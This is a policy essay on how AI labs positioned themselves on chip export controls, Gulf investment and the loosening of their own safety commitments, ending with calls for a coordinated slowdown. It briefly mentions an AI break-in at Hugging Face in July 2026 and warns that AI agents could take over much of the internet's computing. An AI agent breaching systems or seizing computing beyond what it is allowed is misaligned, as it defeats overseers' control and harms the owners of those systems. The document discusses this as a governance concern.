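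Both companies were under strong commercial pressure but took different positions on regulation. Anthropic was close to selling shares when it circulated a bill that had weak audits and made it difficult to block a model. OpenAI was also preparing a share sale when it asked for stricter monitoring and shared limits on development. It had just paused some of its own training, and a rule binding every lab would have reduced the competitive disadvantage of being careful. That gave OpenAI a financial reason to want more regulation, whether or not its fears about its models were sincere.

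## Chip export controls and investment from the Gulf

Most of the rules the labs argued about would have applied to the labs themselves, but export controls on AI chips mainly restrict chipmakers such as Nvidia. They also hold back Chinese developers that compete with American labs. A lab therefore loses little by supporting them, unless it wants to build data centres abroad or has investors who want fewer limits. By 2026 OpenAI wanted to build abroad, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had investors who wanted fewer limits.

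### Performance thresholds and the H20

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Since October 2023 its main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number*

Nvidia's H100, a leading data centre chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Data centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China. BIS also restricts some weaker chips that have high performance for their size, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them to match a banned chip.

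Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips for China that stay just within the rules. The 2022 rules depended partly on how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. BIS closed that gap a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has a TPP of 2,368, below the 2,400 at which the controls started for a chip of its density.

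TPP does not measure memory, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100. Memory speed matters most when people use a finished model, because the chip must read much of the model from memory for each word it generates. The H20 was therefore poor for training large models but good for running them. This gap in the TPP measure became more important with reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, which do much more of their computing while they answer.

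### The diffusion rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the diffusion rule, which set limits on chip exports worldwide. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) describes three tiers, with few restrictions on close allies, some limits on most other countries, and strict controls on adversaries. Buyers in the middle tier could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40m, without a licence. Each middle-tier country had a default allowance of about 50,000 H100 equivalents through 2027.

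Large American cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation, but then had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, just before most of the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most of it was not formally repealed for another 18 months, which left companies unsure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

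### H20 and H200 sales to China

The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales. In December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

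In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was also controlling imports, and approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

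American officials disagreed over chip sales to China. Kessler pushed his staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held up restrictions that Trump had approved three times, according to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026).

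In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 17 November, his acting successor, Colette Kress, said Nvidia would stop selling the H200 in China.

### The November 2026 rule

A new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres, because the controls covered shipping a chip but not using one over the internet. In an unusual statement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule's text.

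Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H100s, fewer than half as many as a single buyer could have imported without a licence under the diffusion rule. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

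Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters file monthly reports (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, and that cloud companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58bn of business since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Congress may go further, as several bills were still pending in mid-November, including one that would let it review licences for chip sales to China.

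### What the labs asked for

| Date | Lab | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Microsoft | Keep the diffusion rule's security standards but drop its limits on quantity |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Restrict the H20 and consider lowering the 1,700-chip threshold |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Keep strict controls on China, move more countries into the top tier and abolish country caps |
| March 2025 | Google | Ease export rules that burden American cloud companies |
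| March 2025 | Meta | Do not restrict open models |
| April 2025 | Anthropic | Strengthen the diffusion rule and do not delay it |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | Altman welcomes the decision to withdraw the rule |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Altman doubts that chip controls on China will work |
| November 2025 | Anthropic, Microsoft | Support the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority |
| November 2025 | Google, Meta | No public position on the GAIN AI Act |
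| January 2026 | Anthropic | Amodei attacks the decision to allow H200 sales |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Strengthen export controls and close loopholes |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Reportedly stops pressing for limits on China |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Supports several chip bills in Congress |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Reportedly supports a push in Congress to limit China's access to chips |

OpenAI and Anthropic had more similar positions on China in March 2025 than their later reputations suggest. In OpenAI's response to the White House, Lehane suggested extending the controls to chips needed for "large-scale inference and RL training", meaning running finished models and training models with reinforcement learning. He did not name the H20, but it was the obvious example of a chip that was good at inference and still legal to sell to China.

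They disagreed about the rest of the world. Lehane wanted to keep three tiers but reserve the middle one for countries with a history of letting chips leak to adversaries. Countries could join the top tier if they committed to using AI in ways that promote their citizens' freedom and the risk of diversion was low. He described the aim as winning as much as possible of the market outside China and its allies. At the Senate hearing of 8 May, Altman said he was glad the government was dropping the diffusion rule and that he preferred "winning diffusion" to stopping it. This was not a new position, since Lehane had used the same phrase in March.

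In its April submission, Anthropic called for more enforcement money and a lower threshold than 1,700 chips, because smugglers could place many orders just below that number. But it also proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres buy more chips if their governments signed agreements to prevent smuggling. Anthropic therefore already accepted large foreign data centres, under some conditions, before its later dealings with the Gulf.

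### Nvidia's attack on Anthropic

Anthropic cited processors hidden in a fake pregnancy bump and others packed with live lobsters as examples of chip smuggling. An Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling, and accused Anthropic of trying to use regulation to win.

Both stories came from real customs cases, but those involved ordinary computer parts, so they were weak evidence about the large servers that AI developers use. The investigation of Megaspeed is more relevant. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce had begun investigating the company in 2024, the year before Nvidia mocked Anthropic's examples. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The authorities have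 not proved that Megaspeed diverted chips, but it was reasonable to worry about smuggling on a commercial scale.

Anthropic's forecast of the benefits of export controls was less careful. The company wrote that computing power doubles every two years, and that by 2027 countries using older chips could face training costs ten times higher than those with the best American technology. At that rate, a tenfold gap takes about six years and eight months to develop. For the forecast to hold, China would have to be using chips from about 2020, but Nvidia had legally sold it better ones since then.

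Later figures are closer to Anthropic's forecast, though they compare chips, not training costs. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

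### Did DeepSeek show that controls had failed?

DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Critics of the controls concluded that Chinese engineers could work around them. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% while local competitors grew. In April 2026 he said conceding that market was "a disservice to our country".

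Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion under the heading "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work". It argued that DeepSeek had probably used frontier chips, some of them bought before the relevant restrictions applied. It also pointed out that Chinese developers named chip restrictions as their main constraint, and that the restrictions forced them to use two to four times as much power for similar results. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was chip bans, not money. His account is fairly credible because he had little to gain from telling Washington that its policy was working.

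The two sides were partly judging the controls by different aims. R1 was evidence of failure if the aim was to stop China from building a competitive model, but one efficient training run proved little if the aim was to limit how many such models China could train and how many people could use them. Amodei made the second argument in a January 2025 essay. He wrote that training costs had been falling quickly for everyone, so a cheaper model was to be expected, and that access to millions of chips would matter more by 2026 or 2027.

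DeepSeek built R1 with chips that the first rule had allowed, so R1 can't show whether strict controls would have worked. Events in November 2026 are better evidence. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Chinese developers face serious trouble now that the American government and American labs are blocking methods they have long relied on. If losing access to rented chips hurts them this much, American chips mattered, and the earlier controls left a large loophole.

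Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia each used DeepSeek's R1 model to support a policy that suited them. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, OpenAI wanted American AI to reach more countries before Chinese AI did, and Nvidia wanted to sell more chips. R1 made export policy more urgent, but it did not determine which policy each company favoured.

### Who gains from which limits

When China can't buy chips, American labs face weaker Chinese rivals and less competition for supply. ARI's advocacy letter *Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) says that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out for about the next 12 months, and that the versions planned for China would need the same scarce memory and packaging. The GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers to offer controlled chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes.

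Limits on chip exports to countries other than China cost cloud companies money. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained in February 2025 that the diffusion rule put partners such as Poland, India and the UAE in the middle tier and would push them towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft had invested $1.5bn in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, in 2024. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had endorsed the GAIN AI Act and that Amazon's cloud business privately supported it. Microsoft therefore opposed limits on its own foreign data centres but supported a bill that would have given it priority over Chinese buyers, and both positions were consistent with its commercial interests.

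The prediction fits Google and Meta less well. Google designs its own AI chips, so priority access to Nvidia's was worth less to it. Meta bought huge numbers of Nvidia chips and would have benefited, but the Journal reported that neither company had taken a position. They may not have wanted to offend an important supplier or the White House, which was asking Congress to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill, and Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) confirmed the following June that it had still not become law.

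The labs have said less in public about the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are. Nvidia objects to building remote controls into its products. Location checks would help a lab that wants export limits enforced, but they would mean more paperwork, and perhaps awkward questions from customers, for a cloud company with data centres in dozens of countries.

By 2026, lawmakers and officials had found a way to answer the cloud companies' main objection. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would ban sales of the most capable chips to adversaries but speed up exports to allies for trusted American companies. The November rule also exempts American companies from its licensing requirement for the five added countries, so Microsoft, Google and Meta can keep expanding there, while local competitors must apply for licences.

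### Did Nvidia's money change the labs' positions?

Anthropic kept speaking out on chip exports after Nvidia agreed to invest in it. Two months after that agreement, at Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later backed several chip bills, and that in September 2026 it left a large technology trade group that was trying to soften the bills.

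This does not prove that Anthropic acted on principle, since tighter controls also hurt its competitors. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling Claude to companies under majority Chinese ownership, including their foreign subsidiaries, which is a stronger sign of conviction. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Accepting some of that loss may have made commercial sense, because a Chinese developer can use Claude's answers to train a rival model.

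OpenAI looks more like a company influenced by its supplier. Nvidia completed a $30bn investment in it in February 2026, and in August agreed to guarantee up to $105bn for the first phase of a data centre that OpenAI will lease in Ohio. On 20 October Politico reported, citing congressional aides and lobbyists, that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict limits on chip sales to China. One aide said that this silence was serving Nvidia's interests.

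The dates complicate this explanation. Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that his instinct was that controls on China would not work, because China could build its own factories or find other workarounds. Nvidia was already a supplier and a small investor by then, but the two largest deals came later. OpenAI's written position also never reversed. In its June 2026 blueprint, the company still asked for stronger controls and called leadership in computing "a frontier safety strategy", though it did not name China, which Lehane had named repeatedly in 2025.

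One lobbyist told Politico that OpenAI had understood there was "no appetite to challenge the president". Later events support this explanation. Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*, relayed a Bloomberg report on 13 November that OpenAI was supporting an effort in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips. Nvidia still had its stake in OpenAI after those three and a half weeks. But Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Huang had resigned, and administration officials were openly criticising the delay in acting against Megaspeed, so OpenAI could now support limits without much political risk.

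OpenAI's staff may also have had an influence. The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy* reports that after the news of the company's silence, the researcher Noam Brown asked on an internal channel, "What is our policy on chip exports?" His question suggests that OpenAI had not made its position clear even to senior employees.

### OpenAI's data centre in the UAE

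On 22 May 2025, nine days after BIS abandoned the diffusion rule, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia would supply the chips. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, already owned shares in OpenAI and was a partner in its Stargate project in the United States.

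The diffusion rule would have made a one-gigawatt site in the UAE much harder to build. The UAE was in the middle tier, and a site that size holds several times as many chips as the rule allowed an entire middle-tier country by default. The partners could have applied for special status, but that also had limits. OpenAI therefore had a direct financial interest in ending country caps when Lehane asked the White House to abolish them in March. The company was probably discussing the project by then, given how soon the announcement followed.

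The project does not fit Lehane's own criteria well. One of the democratic principles he listed was to prevent governments from using AI "to amass power and control their citizens", and the UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. But his proposal would still let a buyer in a middle-tier country import advanced chips if the buyer met the top tier's security requirements, regardless of how the country's government behaved. OpenAI could also make a serious argument for the project that has little to do with democracy, which is that the Emirates would build large data centres anyway and that American companies are better partners for them than Huawei.

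Exporters still need licences to ship advanced chips to the UAE. The November 2026 rule restored the licensing requirement for a group of countries that includes the UAE, and the exemption for American companies applies only to the five newly added countries. As long as OpenAI wants chips in Abu Dhabi, it needs the goodwill of the Commerce Department, which was reluctant to restrict Nvidia's sales to China. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason for its political caution.

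### Amodei's memo on Gulf investment

Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, according to CNBC. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he estimated that the Middle East had $100bn or more to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without such capital. He added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

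Amodei's memo is unusually good evidence because labs almost never give financial need as their reason for changing a position. The reason was also embarrassing. Amodei predicted in the memo that outsiders would accuse the company of hypocrisy, and the employees he was writing to would probably have preferred a nobler reason.

Amodei distinguished between taking money from the Gulf and putting data centres there. He wrote that Anthropic still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because they would give authoritarian governments control over part of the AI supply chain. He wanted purely financial investment that gave the investors no such control. On the narrowest reading, Anthropic changed its rule about whose money to accept but kept its position on chips.

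He admitted that this distinction was weak. Investors who might put money into later rounds would have some "soft power" over the company even without votes or board seats, and the largest sums might come with requests for data centres. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and refusing any that came. That plan depends on the company having the willpower to refuse when it most needs cash. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX helped lead the one in February 2026. Anthropic later supported bills to tighten chip controls, which suggests that the investors did not change its position on China, but this is weak evidence of what it would say about a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

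Amodei also made an argument about competition in the memo. He wrote that Anthropic had wanted a rule to stop every lab from moving closer to the Gulf, because otherwise each would gain by going further than the last. After that effort failed, he thought Anthropic would be at a serious disadvantage if it alone abstained. It is consistent to support a ban on all labs and, without one, do what it would have prohibited. But the argument sets no clear limit, because it would also justify building the data centres if enough rivals did so. Amodei stopped short of that for security reasons.

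### The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's newest models. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* treats this as a sign that controls designed for hardware now extend to AI systems. The diffusion rule would have restricted only exports of model weights, while the June action affected customers who just wanted to use the models through Anthropic.

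Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* explains why the ban threatened more than one company. The valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend largely on the expectation that customers worldwide will buy their best models. A foreign business that fears losing access overnight has a reason to spread its spending or choose a Chinese open model that nobody can switch off. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, expected customers to see the same risk in future models from OpenAI and Google. The immediate loss was smaller, because the models were expensive to run and Anthropic had planned to include them in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks.

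The episode was awkward for Anthropic, which had spent more than a year asking the government to use export controls more aggressively. That same month, Amodei also called for government power to block dangerous models. Neither request amounted to support for the June restrictions, which cut off ordinary foreign customers as well. Anthropic wanted chip controls to keep computing power from adversaries, and the blocking power Amodei described was limited to particular risks.

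Anthropic continued to support chip export control bills that autumn, but it became less willing to give officials discretion over its own products, as the court procedure in its October bill shows. The government had apparently lifted the restrictions by then, since Anthropic's prospectus that month mentioned only the risk of their return. After June, Anthropic had a financial reason to want a judge involved, and it had already faced restrictions without one.

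## Promises to pause and what rivals do

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind them. OpenAI published its own limits on dangerous models that December. Both companies later made parts of these promises depend on what their rivals did. In these revisions they named competition as a reason for the change, which labs seldom do when they change a position.

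### The original promises

Anthropic modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, paired a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. If Anthropic became able to build models that it could not yet protect, it would "pause the scaling" or delay releasing new models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

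Anthropic's promise to pause covered training as well as release, and it applied even if no other lab did the same. But Anthropic judged its own compliance and could rewrite the policy. It had left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, so it was unclear in 2023 what the company would later have to do to avoid a pause. In earlier versions of the policy, the company also warned that it might loosen key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

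OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. OpenAI would not release a model that rated above medium with safeguards in place, or continue developing one that still rated critical.

| | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on its main commitment | May 2025: "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | February 2026: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about its recommendations for the industry |
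| Anthropic, on pausing | September 2023: "we commit to pause the scaling" or delay release when safeguards lag | July 2026: "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment applies |
| OpenAI, on dangerous models | December 2023: no release above medium, no further development at critical | April 2025: safeguards before release at high, and during development at critical |
| OpenAI, on rivals | December 2023: no provision | April 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" |

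### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's 2025 release rules were close to the old ones for most models, because the old framework also let strong safeguards lower a dangerous model's rating to medium. The Decoder reported that an internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

The new clause on competitors was a bigger change. It lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future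 of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, on the framework.

The clause makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's equivalent model prevent little harm. But a model that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger no matter how many others have escaped. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would have done just as much harm if a competitor had been more careless.

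The last condition also sets a low standard when the rival is very careless, since OpenAI could be safer than that rival and still be unsafe. The condition on overall risk therefore matters more, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar language. In the February 2025 revision, Google presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, because Google could hold off on adopting the safeguards even if no rival had released anything dangerous.

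### What replaced Anthropic's commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 separated what the company planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delays in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In February, that term meant models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

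| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it commits to for a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, can show that they contain the risk | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
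| A close rival is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out. It may describe the usual case, because Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in. The commitments to delay also would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but could not speed up research this much. For such models, Anthropic promises only to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones.

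In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, as it always had been. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it went slightly further and promised to "strongly consider" a pause. That states an intention, but the company could consider a pause, decide against it and still comply.

Anthropic gave outsiders more information in exchange. It now publishes safety goals, grades itself on them, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months. If it decides to proceed partly because rivals would pose the danger anyway, the report must describe how its precautions compare with theirs and what it did to encourage regulation. Anthropic's board and the independent trust that can elect most of the board must approve that report. This approval requirement is a stronger check than OpenAI placed on its own competitor clause, though the board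 and the trust are both part of Anthropic's governance.

### The reasons Anthropic published

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite besides its general experience with the policy. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. As an example of the last problem, it cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

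That example is a good reason by the standard of specificity because outsiders can check it. But it also shows why the old promise mattered. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to pause if its models had become dangerous enough to need that level of security and the company could not provide it. The difficulty of the safeguards made that promise harder to keep, but it did not reduce the danger from the models.

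It was also hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case about the risks of the model pursuing its own goals, but would not have triggered an automatic pause. Still, the company revised its commitments just as the old ones were becoming more likely to constrain it.

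Anthropic described the difficulty as a collective action problem, in which each developer's restraint achieves little unless others show it too. It admitted that the situation it feared, where careful labs stop and careless ones move ahead, had "not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast about competition. The statement about "heightened competition" that Firstpost reported fits that forecast, but it also fits a simpler worry about losing customers.

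Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that attributing the change to competitive pressure was oversimplified but not wrong. He reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other lab should make a promise that Anthropic could not. GovAI's reviewers saw some merit in a company admitting that it would not keep a promise, but worried that other developers could use the admission as an excuse.

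California's SB 53 may have provided another motive, since the law made it riskier for a developer to publish an absolute promise and then break it. But this explanation is weak because Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with the law and could easily afford the fines.

### Would a lone pause make AI more dangerous?

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to study the most advanced models and its influence over policy. Its customers and researchers might also move to companies that took fewer precautions.

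Whether this is right depends on how much a pause changes what rivals do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless rival has a 5% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 7%. If the careful lab stops and the rival carries on as before, the chance falls to 5%. The pause increases the overall risk only if it raises the rival's risk by about two percentage points or more, or if the world loses safety research that would have lowered the risk by that much. Anthropic published no estimate of either effect.

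The main objection is that a promise that lapses under competition fails when it is most needed. A lab with a long lead can delay without falling behind, and a lab whose rivals are all careful has little reason to be less careful. Labs are most tempted to skip safeguards when a careless rival is close behind, and Anthropic now makes no commitment to delay in that case. Competition was also foreseeable in September 2023, since OpenAI had already released GPT-4 and Google was trying to catch up.

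Anthropic can reply that an unconditional promise is just as useless if the company abandons it under pressure, and that with a conditional one, rivals at least know what would persuade the company to slow down. The old promise did have some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. But Anthropic also says those safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so this success is weak evidence that it would have kept the promise if they had cost much more.

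One company's actions can also weaken several labs' conditional promises at once. If a fourth company released a dangerous model with few safeguards, OpenAI could relax its requirements under its competitor clause, as long as it stayed safer than that company. Anthropic could no longer be confident that all its rivals were containing the risk, so its commitment to match them would lapse. Safety standards could therefore fall without either lab breaking its own policy or agreeing to lower them.

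### Lab leaders call for a joint slowdown

By mid-2026 the labs were asking for the coordination that a collective action problem requires. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers also signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared a coming explosion in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

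The prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline is a standard problem in game theory. Two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Labs that will slow down only if their rivals do are in this position.

In September, Amodei (2026) took up the petition's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also cited the break-in, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computing. He gave no calculation for that period, but the break-in was new evidence, since it happened after Anthropic rewrote its policy.

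Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, and that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

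Within a day, Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk posted, "Dario is right." *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. This would make it easier for outsiders to check whether a lab was keeping its promises, which they could not do with the pledges of 2023.

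In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether Anthropic should have so much influence over the pace of AI development when it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A joint slowdown could help the leading company keep its lead, so Anthropic's enthusiasm for one is weak evidence that it was making a sacrifice. This explanation works less well for OpenAI, which had fallen behind Anthropic in revenue and would have had more reason to try to catch up. OpenAI could still have gained, though, if a slowdown reduced the cost of keeping pace.

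### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two labs that agreed to improve their products more slowly could face claims that they had deprived customers of competition. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of such claims might deter labs even from demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

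Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety. He wrote that governments only had to permit the talks, not take part in them. Constantin noted that the European Union could not grant an equivalent, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Altman thought OpenAI's safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. He was right about work a company can do alone, such as giving evaluators access or delaying its own model, but not about a shared limit on progress, which rivals would have to agree on.

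The request met resistance. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, well beyond permission to talk. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Their suspicion has some basis, since companies allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products could also use the agreement to spend less or keep out challengers. If the government set the limit, this danger would be smaller, because the labs would not need to agree among themselves.

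On 18 September, six days after Altman's endorsement was reported, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company was by then called. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged harm falls on people who pay for the companies' products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements, including Amodei's about needing a waiver and Altman's about not waiting for one.

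Those statements are weak evidence of an agreement. US courts generally require more than proof that competitors acted alike or praised the same idea. Amodei's request for permission suggests that he thought the labs could not yet lawfully agree on a pace. Altman's promise to match Anthropic looks more like one company accepting another's offer, but it concerned access for evaluators, not slower releases.

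Even so, the suit shows that Amodei's legal worry had some basis. The worry does not help explain why Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment, because antitrust law restricts agreements between companies, and a company can pause on its own without making one.

### Has joint slowing replaced the earlier promise?

In November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a much higher bar than in the 2023 policy, under which Anthropic would have paused if its own safeguards were not ready.

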